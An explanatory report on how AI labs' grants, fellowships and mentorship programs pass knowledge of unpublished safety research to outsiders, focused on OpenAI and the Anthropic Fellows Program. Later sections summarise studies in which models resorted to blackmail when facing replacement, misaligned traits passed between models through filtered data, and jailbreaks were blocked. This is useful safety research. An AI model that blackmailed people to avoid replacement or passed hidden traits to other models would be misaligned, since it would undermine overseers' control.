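# Fellowships, Grants and Mentorship Run by AI Labs as Channels for Coordinating Safety Research

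## Unpublished safety research and the programs that connect labs with outsiders

Frontier labs, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. They also employ researchers who study how their models fail or do harm, and how to prevent it. Some of this safety research deals with practical risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or following instructions an attacker has hidden in a document (prompt injection). Other research deals with more distant risks, such as a model pursuing aims its developers never intended and gathering power to achieve them. Work to keep a model's behaviour in line with human intentions is usually called alignment.

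University groups, nonprofit institutes and independent researchers work on the same safety problems as the labs. They can read what the labs publish and experiment on their public products, but they cannot see the labs' unpublished research, whether finished or under way, so they may repeat it without knowing. Labs fund or staff grant, fellowship and mentorship programs that bring their researchers together with outsiders. These programs exist mainly to produce research and train people, but they also give outsiders a chance to hear what a lab is already doing.

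### Why part of the work stays inside

Safety research probably goes unpublished most often because a paper takes a long time to bring up to a lab's standards, and a team that has already fixed a problem in its own model gains little by writing up the fix. Much of the work is also engineering on top of published methods, which the team doesn't consider novel enough for a paper, even where the small improvements add up. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, is the fullest public discussion of the subject. Its author, then a participant in the mentorship program MATS, thinks such reasons likely explain most of what goes unpublished.

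The risk of misuse is a better reason not to publish. A detailed account of how to break a released model's safeguards would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop. Other safety research is dual-use because it also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as an alignment technique and later helped make chatbots a commercial success. Published descriptions of misbehaving AI might also teach later models to misbehave, since models learn from text on the internet. The researcher Alex Turner, who named this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", does not think pessimists should stop sharing their views because of it.

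Labs may also withhold safety research for commercial reasons. A method that stops a model from cheating on its tests makes for a better product, and a lab that doesn't share the method keeps that advantage. It would also be ahead of its rivals if regulators tightened the rules. The LessWrong post calls withholding important results for such reasons "safety hoarding" and compares it to a practice in the self-driving car industry. In an April 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry and found that companies withheld crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. This makes the motive credible for AI labs, but it doesn't show that anyone there acts on it.

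Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage publication. Good safety papers earn a lab respect, but a paper invites bad press if it describes a problem without a remedy, or offers a remedy that the lab has found too expensive to use in its own products. A commenter on the post recalled the hostile news coverage of Anthropic after it reported that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests.

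### The evidence, lab by lab

Only insiders could know how much safety research each lab leaves unpublished, and none of them has published a count. The available evidence is testimony, which varies considerably in quality. The LessWrong post describes four private conversations with unnamed people, two about OpenAI and two about Anthropic. Its author is confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why.

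Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work "isn't published" and that it ought to release more. He had seen the work first hand, but he made the remark in passing and gave no figures, and the safety work he had seen mostly concerned practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both statements can be true if most of the unpublished work concerns practical risks.

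Whether OpenAI's staff meet resistance when they try to publish seems to depend on who they are. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. Gao conceded that he is unusually willing to ignore pressure and that an average colleague might have a different experience. A former policy researcher told the post's author that the approval process had gained steps over the years, and that work that presented a problem without a solution was much harder to get approved. A former member of the technical staff remembered more freedom on the Superalignment team, which OpenAI has since disbanded.

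Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes another anonymous former employee, who described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He also said that researchers who expect a refusal do not start the project. If he is right, outsiders who assume that OpenAI has studied an awkward question internally could be wrong, because researchers there may never have started the work. OpenAI's economists have made the same complaint. Four people told Wired that the company had grown reluctant to publish findings on AI's economic harms, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI answered that it had only widened the team's scope. The economists' complaint is evidence about how the company tends to review research, but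 it is not direct evidence about safety papers.

The main source on Google DeepMind is an April 2025 Financial Times report that drew on seven current and former scientists. They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, intended to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management could embargo "strategic" papers on generative AI for up to six months and refused to release other papers at all. Researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. They also told the Financial Times that the company had held back work that showed its own models in a poor light and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. None of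 the other testimony here draws on as many people. However, the restrictions apply to AI research in general, and the reporting does not show how many safety papers they have delayed or blocked.

Nicholas Carlini's account is narrower and more informative about safety research. Carlini studies adversarial machine learning, or how attackers can make models fail, and left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years there. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he explained that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to "force my way through" whatever the rules were. He noted that to outsiders he would have seemed to be publishing without trouble, which suggests that a lab's list of papers is an unreliable measure of its openness. His account is signed, first-hand and specifically about security research, but it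 is the view of one departing employee, and he chose to keep the details of his complaints private.

Carlini moved to Anthropic, where he judged that people publish safety research because they think companies should not compete on safety. He admitted he had received assurances that another recruit might not get. The two Anthropic researchers in the LessWrong post gave similar accounts. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though not all of it. The other said in 2025 that staff were largely free to publish and that teams weighed the usefulness of a result against the effort of writing it up. None of the three is a neutral source, but they describe a lab where more work goes unpublished for lack of time than because publication is forbidden.

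In December 2025 OpenAI opened a blog for alignment research that is too early or too narrow for a full paper. Its introductory post, *Hello World*, promises work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". In the launch notice, *Announcing*, a member of the alignment team wrote that on joining the company in January they had found more safety research than expected, much of it without an outlet. This is good evidence that cost and format keep a lot of work inside the labs, and the blog matches a remedy that the LessWrong post had proposed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* serves a similar purpose.

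Some Google DeepMind staff in London have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google even after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. Google said it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed the terms for new ones. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. A ban on criticism differs from a limit on papers, but it may make employees more guarded in the conversations with outsiders that make up much of mentorship.

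### Duplicated effort, and the case for some repetition

Duplicated effort is outside work that repeats a lab's internal work because the outside researchers did not know about it. Deliberately checking a lab's finding is replication, so it does not count. The LessWrong post describes a second cost that is easier to overlook. Outsiders who do not know what the labs are doing have to guess, and if they all assume the labs are working on an obvious question, nobody may be working on it.

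A footnote in the same post contains the best argument for not worrying too much. Outside research is public, so an outside team that rediscovers a lab's private technique makes it available to every other lab, including those that invest little in safety. A second team will also often use different models and a different experimental set-up, which helps show whether a result holds generally.

The point about availability seems right, whatever the outside team knew when it began. The point about validation holds only if someone can compare the two results, and while one of them is unpublished, only the lab can. Neither point justifies keeping outsiders ignorant, because a team that knew of the internal result could still choose to replicate it, varying the conditions most in doubt, or to work on something else. The loss is greatest when an idea has failed, because a lab has little reason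 to write up a failure and several outside teams may each spend months rediscovering it.

Two groups whose work overlaps may not be duplicating effort. Anthropic's blog lists a paper on "inoculation prompting", in which researchers train a model on examples of cheating while explicitly asking it to cheat, and find that it does not develop a habit of cheating. In October 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, listed a different paper on a technique with the same name. The name is distinctive enough to suggest that the groups had been in touch before they published. If they had, the two papers would be closer to useful replication than to waste.

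In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, drew up an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to sharing information with one another on threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The agreement's published description does not mention alignment or control methods, and the exchange is between companies, so outside researchers need another route.

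### Three kinds of program

Programs that connect labs with outside researchers are usually of three kinds, though the terms of individual programs differ. A grant funds a project that the recipient carries out outside the lab. A fellowship pays a person for a fixed term of research under a mentor, usually without making the fellow an employee of the lab. The mentor is the researcher who proposes or approves the project and supervises it. In the third kind, an independent organisation runs the program and lab employees serve as mentors.

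| | Grant | Fellowship | Mentorship in a third party's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The lab, directly or through an outside fund | The lab | The third party, largely from donations |
| Who chooses the topic | The applicant, within the call for proposals | The fellow and a mentor at the lab | The mentor, or the fellow with the mentor's approval |
| Who supervises | The recipient's own institution, if anyone | A mentor at the lab | A lab employee acting as mentor |
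| Who controls publication | The recipient, under the terms of the grant | The fellow and mentor, subject to any review by the lab | The fellow and mentor; the mentor's employer may ask to review joint work |

Some lab grants reach researchers through another organization. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a global fund for independent research that another body administers. MATS, the best-known third-party program, depends on a small circle of donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI among the gravest risks.

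### Six stages at which internal work can become known

What an outsider picks up in these programs is seldom a full result. More often it is a hint about whether a topic is worth pursuing. A positive signal is an indication from a lab that outside work on a topic would be useful, and a negative signal is an indication that the lab is already working on it, or has tried it and failed. Either may come at any of these stages:

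1. The call for proposals lists topics on which the lab or fund wants work. Anyone can read it, so it gives a positive signal to the whole field. A topic's absence is hard to interpret, since the lab may consider it finished, unimportant or too sensitive to name.
2. During selection, reviewers who know the internal work can turn down a proposal that repeats it. The applicant learns of the overlap only if they give their reasons.
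3. In the project pitch, a mentor offers ideas to prospective fellows or responds to theirs. A mentor who knows that colleagues have covered a topic can steer the fellow elsewhere before the work begins.
4. Supervision brings regular meetings, in which the mentor reacts to each result knowing what colleagues have tried. The fellow may also have internal access, meaning the use of unreleased models, code, data or tools.
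5. Publication carries the finding to everyone else, unless the lab intervenes through publication review, a check before release with power to delay, change or stop a paper.
6. Hiring shows a former fellow the internal work in full, and places that person under the same duty of confidentiality as the rest of the staff.

The first three stages come early enough to keep a team from starting a redundant project, but of these only the call reaches people who never apply. What a mentor can share also depends on why the work is unpublished. A mentor can describe in a few minutes a result that nobody had time to write up, but may not be allowed to mention one that the lab is withholding because of concerns about misuse or competition, however well the program is designed.

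Unpublished research also spreads through personal contacts. A former OpenAI employee quoted in the LessWrong post said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", and according to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners who work in the same office or at a frontier lab. Researchers with friends at a lab may learn little from a fellowship that they would not have heard anyway, but a call for proposals may be the only signal available to a researcher in another country who knows no one at a lab.

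## OpenAI: the 2023 Superalignment Fast Grants and the 2026 Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's two best-known programs for outside safety researchers began more than two years apart. The Superalignment Fast Grants of December 2023 paid for projects that recipients carried out at their own institutions. The Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI announced in April 2026, pays outsiders to do research for just under five months with mentors from the company. Between the two programs, OpenAI dissolved the team behind the grants, and the team's two leaders left.

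### The grants and who paid for them

OpenAI's Superalignment team began work in mid-2023 on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. A few months later, the company offered $10 million through its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, "in partnership with Eric Schmidt", the former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. OpenAI wanted people new to alignment and required no experience in it. It also hoped to pay the research money directly to the students, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to spend it.

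OpenAI closed applications on February 18, 2024 and had promised an answer within four weeks. It funded 50 of the 2,700 applicants, according to *Research Highlight*, a profile of one recipient by the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million on those 50, the average award was $200,000, close to the bottom of the advertised range. There can't have been many $2 million awards, since each would have used a fifth of the fund.

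OpenAI did not say how much of the money came from Schmidt. TechCrunch reported at launch that he was providing "a portion" of it, according to an automated summary, Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming and wants to build tools*. The only figure comes from a commenter on Yadav's Effective Altruism Forum post about the grants. The commenter wrote, without citing a source, that at least half the funding came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI was publicising and administering the program. If that is right, OpenAI put in at most $5 million, less than the £5.6 million it later gave to the Alignment Project's £27 million fund, by UK AISI's figures. Schmidt's share makes little difference to what grantees could learn, however, since OpenAI chose the topics and supplied the researchers they were to talk to.

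### What grantees could learn, and when

The call for proposals gave the earliest information about what research OpenAI wanted. OpenAI named three main directions. Under weak-to-strong generalization, it asked how a strong model behaves when its supervisor is weaker, as people would be if AI overtook them. Under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, it asked whether researchers could build a lie detector for AI. Under scalable oversight, it asked how AI systems could help people judge the work of other AI systems on complex tasks. A looser list followed, including honesty, resistance to deliberate attacks, and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

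On weak-to-strong generalization OpenAI gave outsiders far more than a question. At the same time as the call it released a paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), together with code. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superhuman model, so the researchers let a small model stand in for the person. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by how far the larger model rose above its supervisor, compared with how far it could have risen:

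share of gap recovered = (large model trained on weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model trained on correct labels − small model)

Each term is an accuracy score. A result of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a result of 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. On language tasks, GPT-4 usually outperformed the GPT-2-sized model that supervised it, but it fell well short of what it could do with correct labels. The researchers then changed the training to encourage the large model to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels, which helped on most of the 22 sets of language tasks. The approach did much worse with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training.

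This was probably the most useful thing grantees learned from OpenAI, and they had it before they applied. The paper reported poor results as well as good ones, and the code let outside groups start from OpenAI's own set-up instead of guessing at it. Outsiders took up the topic quickly. Zhiyuan Li of TTIC and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton won a joint grant in April 2024 to study the theory behind the effect. Li told TTIC that OpenAI had shown the effect in experiments but had also found simple training on weak labels to be "not enough", and that he and Arora hoped to design better algorithms.

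*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) acknowledges partial support from another of the grants. It sets out conditions under which a student model can correct its teacher's errors and do well on examples the teacher could not label. It appeared in May, about a month after Li and Arora's award, so its authors had probably done most of the work before any money arrived. If so, OpenAI's published paper influenced their research more than the grant did.

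The call gave outsiders little idea of what OpenAI was working on itself. In mid-2024 the company published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, on training AI models to point out mistakes in code, which is very close to the call's question about scalable oversight. Its acknowledgments include thanks to Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team, "for their vision of superalignment", so the project may have been under way while OpenAI was inviting outsiders to work on the same question. Applicants can learn from a call that a lab wants work on a broad topic and still not know that the lab has a project almost identical to the one they are about to propose.

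OpenAI's reviewers could have noticed such an overlap, since the applications showed them what outsiders were planning. But they had about four weeks to judge 2,700 proposals, so they probably didn't have time to explain many rejections.

For anything more specific, grantees had to talk to OpenAI's staff. In its answers to applicants' questions, OpenAI promised to invite grantees to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and alignment researchers from elsewhere. It hoped they would use it to "exchange research ideas and intermediate updates", and it planned to hold office hours as well. Because this contact began after the grants were awarded, it came too late to stop anyone from proposing a redundant project, though early enough for a grantee to change course. OpenAI did not specify how many of its researchers would take part or how freely they could discuss unpublished work. Even if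 they disclosed nothing, the Slack could have kept grantees from duplicating one another's projects.

In return, grantees only had to send OpenAI a brief progress email every quarter and make their results public at the end of the grant. The emails would have kept OpenAI informed about the grantees, but OpenAI did not commit to reporting back to them. The publication requirement was more useful to other researchers, although they might have to wait a year or longer for the results. According to Best of AI's summary, the Superalignment team also promised that OpenAI would share its own superalignment research publicly. Publishing that work promptly would have prevented more duplicated effort than any chat channel.

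### One grantee's output

Yu Meng, who became an assistant professor at the University of Virginia in 2024, received $200,000. Alignment is one of several interests for Meng, whose homepage describes his research as aimed at "more capable, efficient, and aligned" language models. The paper most clearly linked to his grant, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2025), appeared more than a year after the awards. It credits the grant alongside the US National Science Foundation and the companies NVIDIA and Lambda.

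Zhu and colleagues studied a common way of training models to reason. The model attempts a maths problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and each attempt earns a reward of +1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong. The quantity that training tries to make as small as possible then splits into two parts:

loss = −(total probability of the correct answers) + (total probability of the wrong answers)

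The first part pushes the model towards its correct answers and the second pushes it away from its wrong ones. The researchers trained two open models from the Qwen family on 7,500 problems, using only one part at a time. Training on wrong answers alone improved on the original model and often matched standard methods that use both. Training on correct answers alone made one model more accurate on its first attempt, but its answers became less varied. With more than eight attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

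Their explanation is that penalising a wrong step spreads its probability over the alternatives that were already plausible under the model, whereas rewarding a right step takes probability away from every alternative, including others that would also have led to the correct answer.

The group published its paper and code, as the grant required, and a leading machine learning conference accepted the paper. But the work is only loosely related to the problem the grants were meant to address. It makes models better at maths, where a program can check the answers, whereas the Superalignment team was worried about tasks where nobody can check them. Outsiders working in this area also ran a high risk of duplicating internal work. OpenAI had been offering reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning since September 2024 without publishing the details of their training, so its staff may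 already have known how much a model can learn from wrong answers alone. Meng's group could usefully have asked OpenAI's researchers about this, but there is no public record of whether they did.

Another paper from the group, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the call and bears directly on scalable oversight. It examines whether AI judges favour their own answers because those answers are better. The researchers had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others, on problems with checkable solutions. Strong models were mostly right to prefer their own answers. However, the strongest judge still chose its own answer 86% of the time when it had got a maths problem wrong and the other model had got it right. Letting judges reason at length before deciding reduced the bias. It is unclear whether the grant helped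 to pay for this work.

*InstructRAG* (2024), also from Meng's group, credits a different OpenAI scheme, the Researcher Access Program. A list of a grantee's papers is a poor guide to what a particular grant achieved, because even OpenAI alone can support the same group through more than one program.

### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Li and Arora had received their grant the month before. A grantee who started in April would have had to send OpenAI a first quarterly email in July, two months after the team that requested it was dissolved.

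The money and the duty to publish could survive without the team, but conversation with OpenAI's researchers was much harder to replace because it relied on people who knew the internal work and were inclined to talk about it. OpenAI credited Sutskever, Leike and Collin Burns, the lead author of the weak-to-strong paper, among the contributors to its announcement of the grants. Sutskever went on to co-found Safe Superintelligence and had raised $1 billion for it by September, according to Axios' *New bidding war for AI's biggest brains* (2024). Leike wrote as he left that safety culture and processes at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he then joined Anthropic.

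Other staff could have kept the Slack going, and the paper on AI critics shows that some of the research continued. But the former OpenAI employee who found more freedom to publish on the Superalignment team remembered it as unusually open. Grantees probably lost touch with the part of the company most willing to share information with them.

No grantee seems to have said publicly whether the Slack stayed active or the office hours took place. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because researchers rarely write about group chats. OpenAI had hoped to continue the student fellowship after its first year if it went well, but there is no sign of a second round.

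### The Safety Fellowship

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the Safety Fellowship as a pilot. Its stated aims were to support independent work on safety and alignment and to bring new researchers into the field. Applications closed on May 3, with decisions due by July 25, and the program runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and a mentor from OpenAI, and should produce a substantial piece of work by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. OpenAI invited applications from computer scientists, social scientists and specialists in cybersecurity, privacy and human-computer interaction, and gave more weight to research ability than to formal credentials.

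The fellowship's priority areas are safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents, and misuse that could do severe harm. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) presented the program as expanding the company's safety efforts beyond its own staff. However, the list of priorities is a vague guide to what OpenAI wants from outsiders. Most safety research would fit somewhere in it, and it would not show an applicant interested in AI agents which questions about agents OpenAI had already answered. OpenAI also did not issue the list with a paper and code like those that came with the grants.

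Fellows get credits for OpenAI's API, the interface paying customers use to build software on its models, but no access to internal systems. They see roughly what a customer sees and can learn about unpublished work only through conversation. OpenAI has also been cautious with outside evaluators. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reports that evaluators' access under a November 2026 pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

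The program started at least seven weeks after the decisions, which gave mentors enough time to redirect a project that overlapped with internal work, but only if they knew about that work. OpenAI did not name the mentors in its announcement, so applicants could not write a proposal for a mentor familiar with their topic and had to trust the company to match them well.

Fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a research centre where people from several AI safety organisations have desks. Researchers in the Bay Area often share unpublished results with friends and officemates, so fellows there may hear as much from people working nearby as from their mentors, while remote fellows have fewer chances to hear such results.

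Criticism began on the day of the announcement. Hours earlier, The New Yorker had published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to The Next Web, they reported that the company had dissolved its Superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and had dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its US tax filings. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a representative answered, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing." Farrow pointed out the timing on social media.

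The timing alone is not strong evidence that OpenAI created the fellowship to deflect the story, because a program with mentors, a timetable and an outside workspace takes more than a few hours to arrange. But magazines usually check facts with a company well before they publish, so OpenAI could have chosen the announcement date with the article in mind.

The Next Web's more serious complaint was that the fellowship directs outsiders towards safety questions "at arm's length" and does nothing to rebuild safety teams inside the company. It pointed to three such teams that OpenAI had closed in less than two years: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October, and Mission Alignment in February 2026. The Next Web overstated the case by calling Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a seven-person group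 whose job was to promote the company's stated mission, and OpenAI moved its members to other teams.

OpenAI's research blog shows that the company still employs alignment researchers, so the fellowship has not replaced all internal work. The complaint is still relevant to what fellows can learn, because an outside program can pass on knowledge of internal research only if enough people inside do that research and have time to mentor.

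In early December 2026 the fellowship was a little past its midpoint. There appears to be no public list of the fellows or their topics, and no published output. Fellows have until February to finish, so it is too early to expect results. But a list of topics would already help other researchers avoid repeating the fellows' projects, and OpenAI could publish one without revealing anything about its internal work.

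### The two designs compared

| | Superalignment Fast Grants | Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Available before applying | Research questions, a detailed paper and its code | A list of broad areas |
| Time for selection | About four weeks promised | Up to twelve weeks |
| Contact with OpenAI staff | Slack and office hours, promised to all grantees | A mentor throughout the program |
| Reporting | A short email every quarter | Continuing contact with the mentor |
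| Results | Grantees must make them public | Fellows must produce a substantial output |

The grants were better than the fellowship at informing people who never took part. Anyone could read the weak-to-strong paper and run the code, and grantees had to release their findings. When it announced the fellowship, OpenAI asked for work "relevant to the broader research community" but did not explicitly require fellows to publish. If few of them publish, the program will mostly benefit the fellows.

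The fellowship looks like the better source for participants. A mentor who follows a project for months can spot an overlap the researcher would not have known to ask about, whereas a grantee on Slack had to think of the right question and hope that someone who knew the answer would reply. The fellowship is also less vulnerable to a reorganisation at OpenAI, because it lasts only five months and the company could replace one mentor more easily than a whole team. But neither program gave applicants a way to ask, before writing a proposal, whether OpenAI was already working on their idea. An answer at that stage would have saved them the most work.

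## The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's researchers "pitch" project ideas to the people accepted into the Anthropic Fellows Program, and each fellow picks one and develops it with a mentor. Someone who knows at least part of the lab's internal work has therefore considered the topic before the fellow starts, so the fellow is less likely to repeat work the lab has already done. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, four times the number of applicants OpenAI funded through its Superalignment grants.

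### From a pilot to rolling cohorts

Anthropic announced the program in December 2024 as a six-month, full-time pilot for 10 to 15 people. Over the previous year, Anthropic's researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and several of its staff had started out as such collaborators. The pilot formalized this practice and let people without ties to Anthropic apply. Anthropic intended it mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research, and aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author.

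In the pilot, Anthropic paid fellows $2,100 a week and budgeted about $10,000 a month per fellow for computing, data collected from people and other research costs. For the cohort it recruited in August 2025, it offered fellowships of about two months, with a possible extension of four more. By January 2026, it had lengthened the initial term to four months, again with a possible extension, and was running several cohorts a year. The stipend had risen to $3,850 a week and the computing budget to about $15,000 a month.

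At those rates a four-month fellow costs roughly $127,000, not counting the mentor's time, compared with about $115,000 for a six-month fellow in the pilot. Research money is about $60,000 in both cases, so the whole increase is in pay. Fellows now have four months instead of six to spend the same research budget, which favours projects that can start quickly. Applications are open all year, and the cut-off for the cohort starting in January 2027 was October 18, 2026.

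Anthropic leaves much of the administration to Constellation, the Berkeley research centre where OpenAI's Safety Fellows can also work. Constellation manages applications and interviews and runs the Berkeley workspace. Fellows in Britain have a shared workspace in London, and Anthropic also accepts remote fellows. Constellation's job advertisement for a *Research Program Manager* gives the Anthropic program as an example of the research support its managers provide, and lists their duties as including project management, coaching and helping people into full-time jobs afterwards.

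A fellow may therefore have a mentor who knows Anthropic's internal work and a manager who follows many projects at once. The manager is well placed to notice when two fellows are doing nearly the same thing. But Constellation's staff do not work for Anthropic, so they probably know little about its teams' work, and only the mentor can notice when a fellow is duplicating it.

### How a fellow gets a project

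Anthropic starts selecting topics before any fellow arrives, and nobody outside the company sees these decisions. In a 2025 advertisement for someone to lead the program, it listed one of the duties as working with senior researchers across the company to "identify high-impact research projects". This stage is the best opportunity to avoid duplicated effort, because mentors can leave out ideas that their own teams have already tried, and a program lead who talks to several teams may notice that one team's idea repeats another's.

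Applicants then go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion about research. Fellows are next matched with mentors, who present ideas for the fellows to choose from. For the first cohort, Anthropic scheduled matching for March 2025, the month the fellows started. Fellows usually change the idea they choose. If a fellow wants to extend it in a direction that a colleague of the mentor has already explored, the mentor can suggest another direction, but may not be free to explain why. Hearing only "I don't think that will work" still saves the fellow months, but without the reason, the fellow has nothing to pass on to anyone else.

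During the project, fellows and mentors talk on Slack and hold weekly research meetings, about 17 over the four months. If a mentor realises at the third meeting that the project overlaps with the lab's internal work, the fellow has lost less than a fifth of the fellowship. A grantee who reports to a lab every quarter could lose three months in the same situation.

The last step is a public output. Anthropic originally aimed for every fellow to produce a first-authored paper, but now aims more broadly for something public, such as a paper submission. Fellows have also released software and benchmarks.

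How well this works depends on what the mentors know. The potential mentors Anthropic named for the 2026 cohorts include very senior researchers such as Jan Leike and Collin Burns, both formerly of OpenAI, and Nicholas Carlini, formerly of Google DeepMind. They know what Anthropic is working on and what their former employers had tried by the time they left. They presumably cannot share most of what they know about their former employers' work, but it is bound to influence which ideas they think are worth a fellow's time.

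The arrangement has a drawback for people with their own ideas. Fellows see the projects that mentors offer but cannot tell which ones the mentors dropped, or why. An outsider with a particular experiment in mind cannot use the program to find out whether Anthropic has done it without winning a place and raising it with a mentor. For people who never apply, the closest thing to guidance is *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of problems on which Anthropic wanted to see progress. Anthropic published it in January 2025 and still refers applicants to it. The list is a useful indication of what to work on, but it is nearly two years old.

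### Why fellows mostly use public tools

In the pilot, Anthropic required all projects to use open-source models and publicly available APIs. By 2026, it only expected fellows to "primarily use external infrastructure". Some fellows may therefore get internal access, but by default fellows use tools that any outside researcher with the same budget could use.

Anthropic gave no reason for the rule in either announcement. The most obvious one is security, since fellows are not employees and stay for a few months, and each additional person with access to a lab's unreleased models or code adds risk. Learning a company's internal systems could also take up several weeks of a fellowship that lasts about 17. Papers that use public tools are easier to release, because they contain fewer company secrets, and easier for others to replicate.

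Public tools are the right ones for some research. Fellows studying what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment gave 16 leading models from several companies control of email at simulated firms, with access to sensitive information. Models sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or their goals clashed with the firm's, including the blackmail that brought Anthropic hostile news coverage. The fellows needed only the access a paying customer gets, and internal access at Anthropic would not have helped them test its rivals' models.

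Interpretability research, by contrast, requires access to a model's inner workings, which customers who can only send text and read replies don't have. Researchers can examine and alter the inner workings of an open model. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, used this access to release a public tool for drawing attribution graphs, diagrams that show some of the steps a model took to reach an answer. Their mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, had helped develop the method at Anthropic, which described it in March 2025. Anthropic says researchers can use the fellows' tool to trace these steps in supported models, annotate the graphs, and change values inside the model to see how the output changes.

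This is probably the clearest case of the program preventing duplicated effort. The people who knew the original best supervised a single public version. Without it, anyone who wanted to use the method would have had to build their own version, and several groups might have done so at once.

Knowledge has also passed from fellows to Anthropic. The company credits a fellow with a method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. From a handful of examples, the system learns to block the whole class of attack. Anthropic made this a key part of its protections for models that might help someone build dangerous weapons. It lists the method among the first cohort's results, but its blog carries a paper on the same approach from November 2024, four months before that cohort began. Some of the work therefore probably came out of the informal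 collaborations that preceded the program.

Fellows who use only public tools are in the same position as OpenAI's Safety Fellows, and hear about unpublished research only in conversation.

### One project from matching to paper

Alex Cloud and Minh Le were in the first cohort, which started in March 2025. Anthropic names them as the fellows behind its best-known project, on an effect called subliminal learning, and lists Samuel Marks and Owain Evans among their mentors. Marks works at Anthropic and also mentors at MATS. According to his MATS profile, he leads a team looking for ways to judge an AI system by whether its internal thinking looks suspicious, rather than by its behaviour alone. Evans runs Truthful AI, a separate research group in Berkeley.

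The project examined what happens when one model learns from text that another has written. The first model is the teacher and the second the student. In the example Anthropic uses to explain it, the experiment goes as follows:

1. The researchers take a teacher that has an unusual trait, a love of owls.
2. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, which have nothing to do with owls.
3. The researchers train a student on the numbers.
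4. They test the student and find that it now prefers owls as well.

Harmful traits spread in the same way. A student could become misaligned by learning from a misaligned teacher, even when the teacher's written reasoning looked harmless. Rigorously filtering the text did not stop the effect. However, it occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model, which is the model that developers train further to make more specialised versions.

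The signal is more likely to consist of small statistical patterns that affect only models with the same starting point as the teacher than of a coded message about owls. A capable student model of any origin might be expected to pick up a coded message, but only one closely related to the teacher picks up this signal. This would also explain why filtering failed, because a filter screens for content that a person or another model would recognise as bad.

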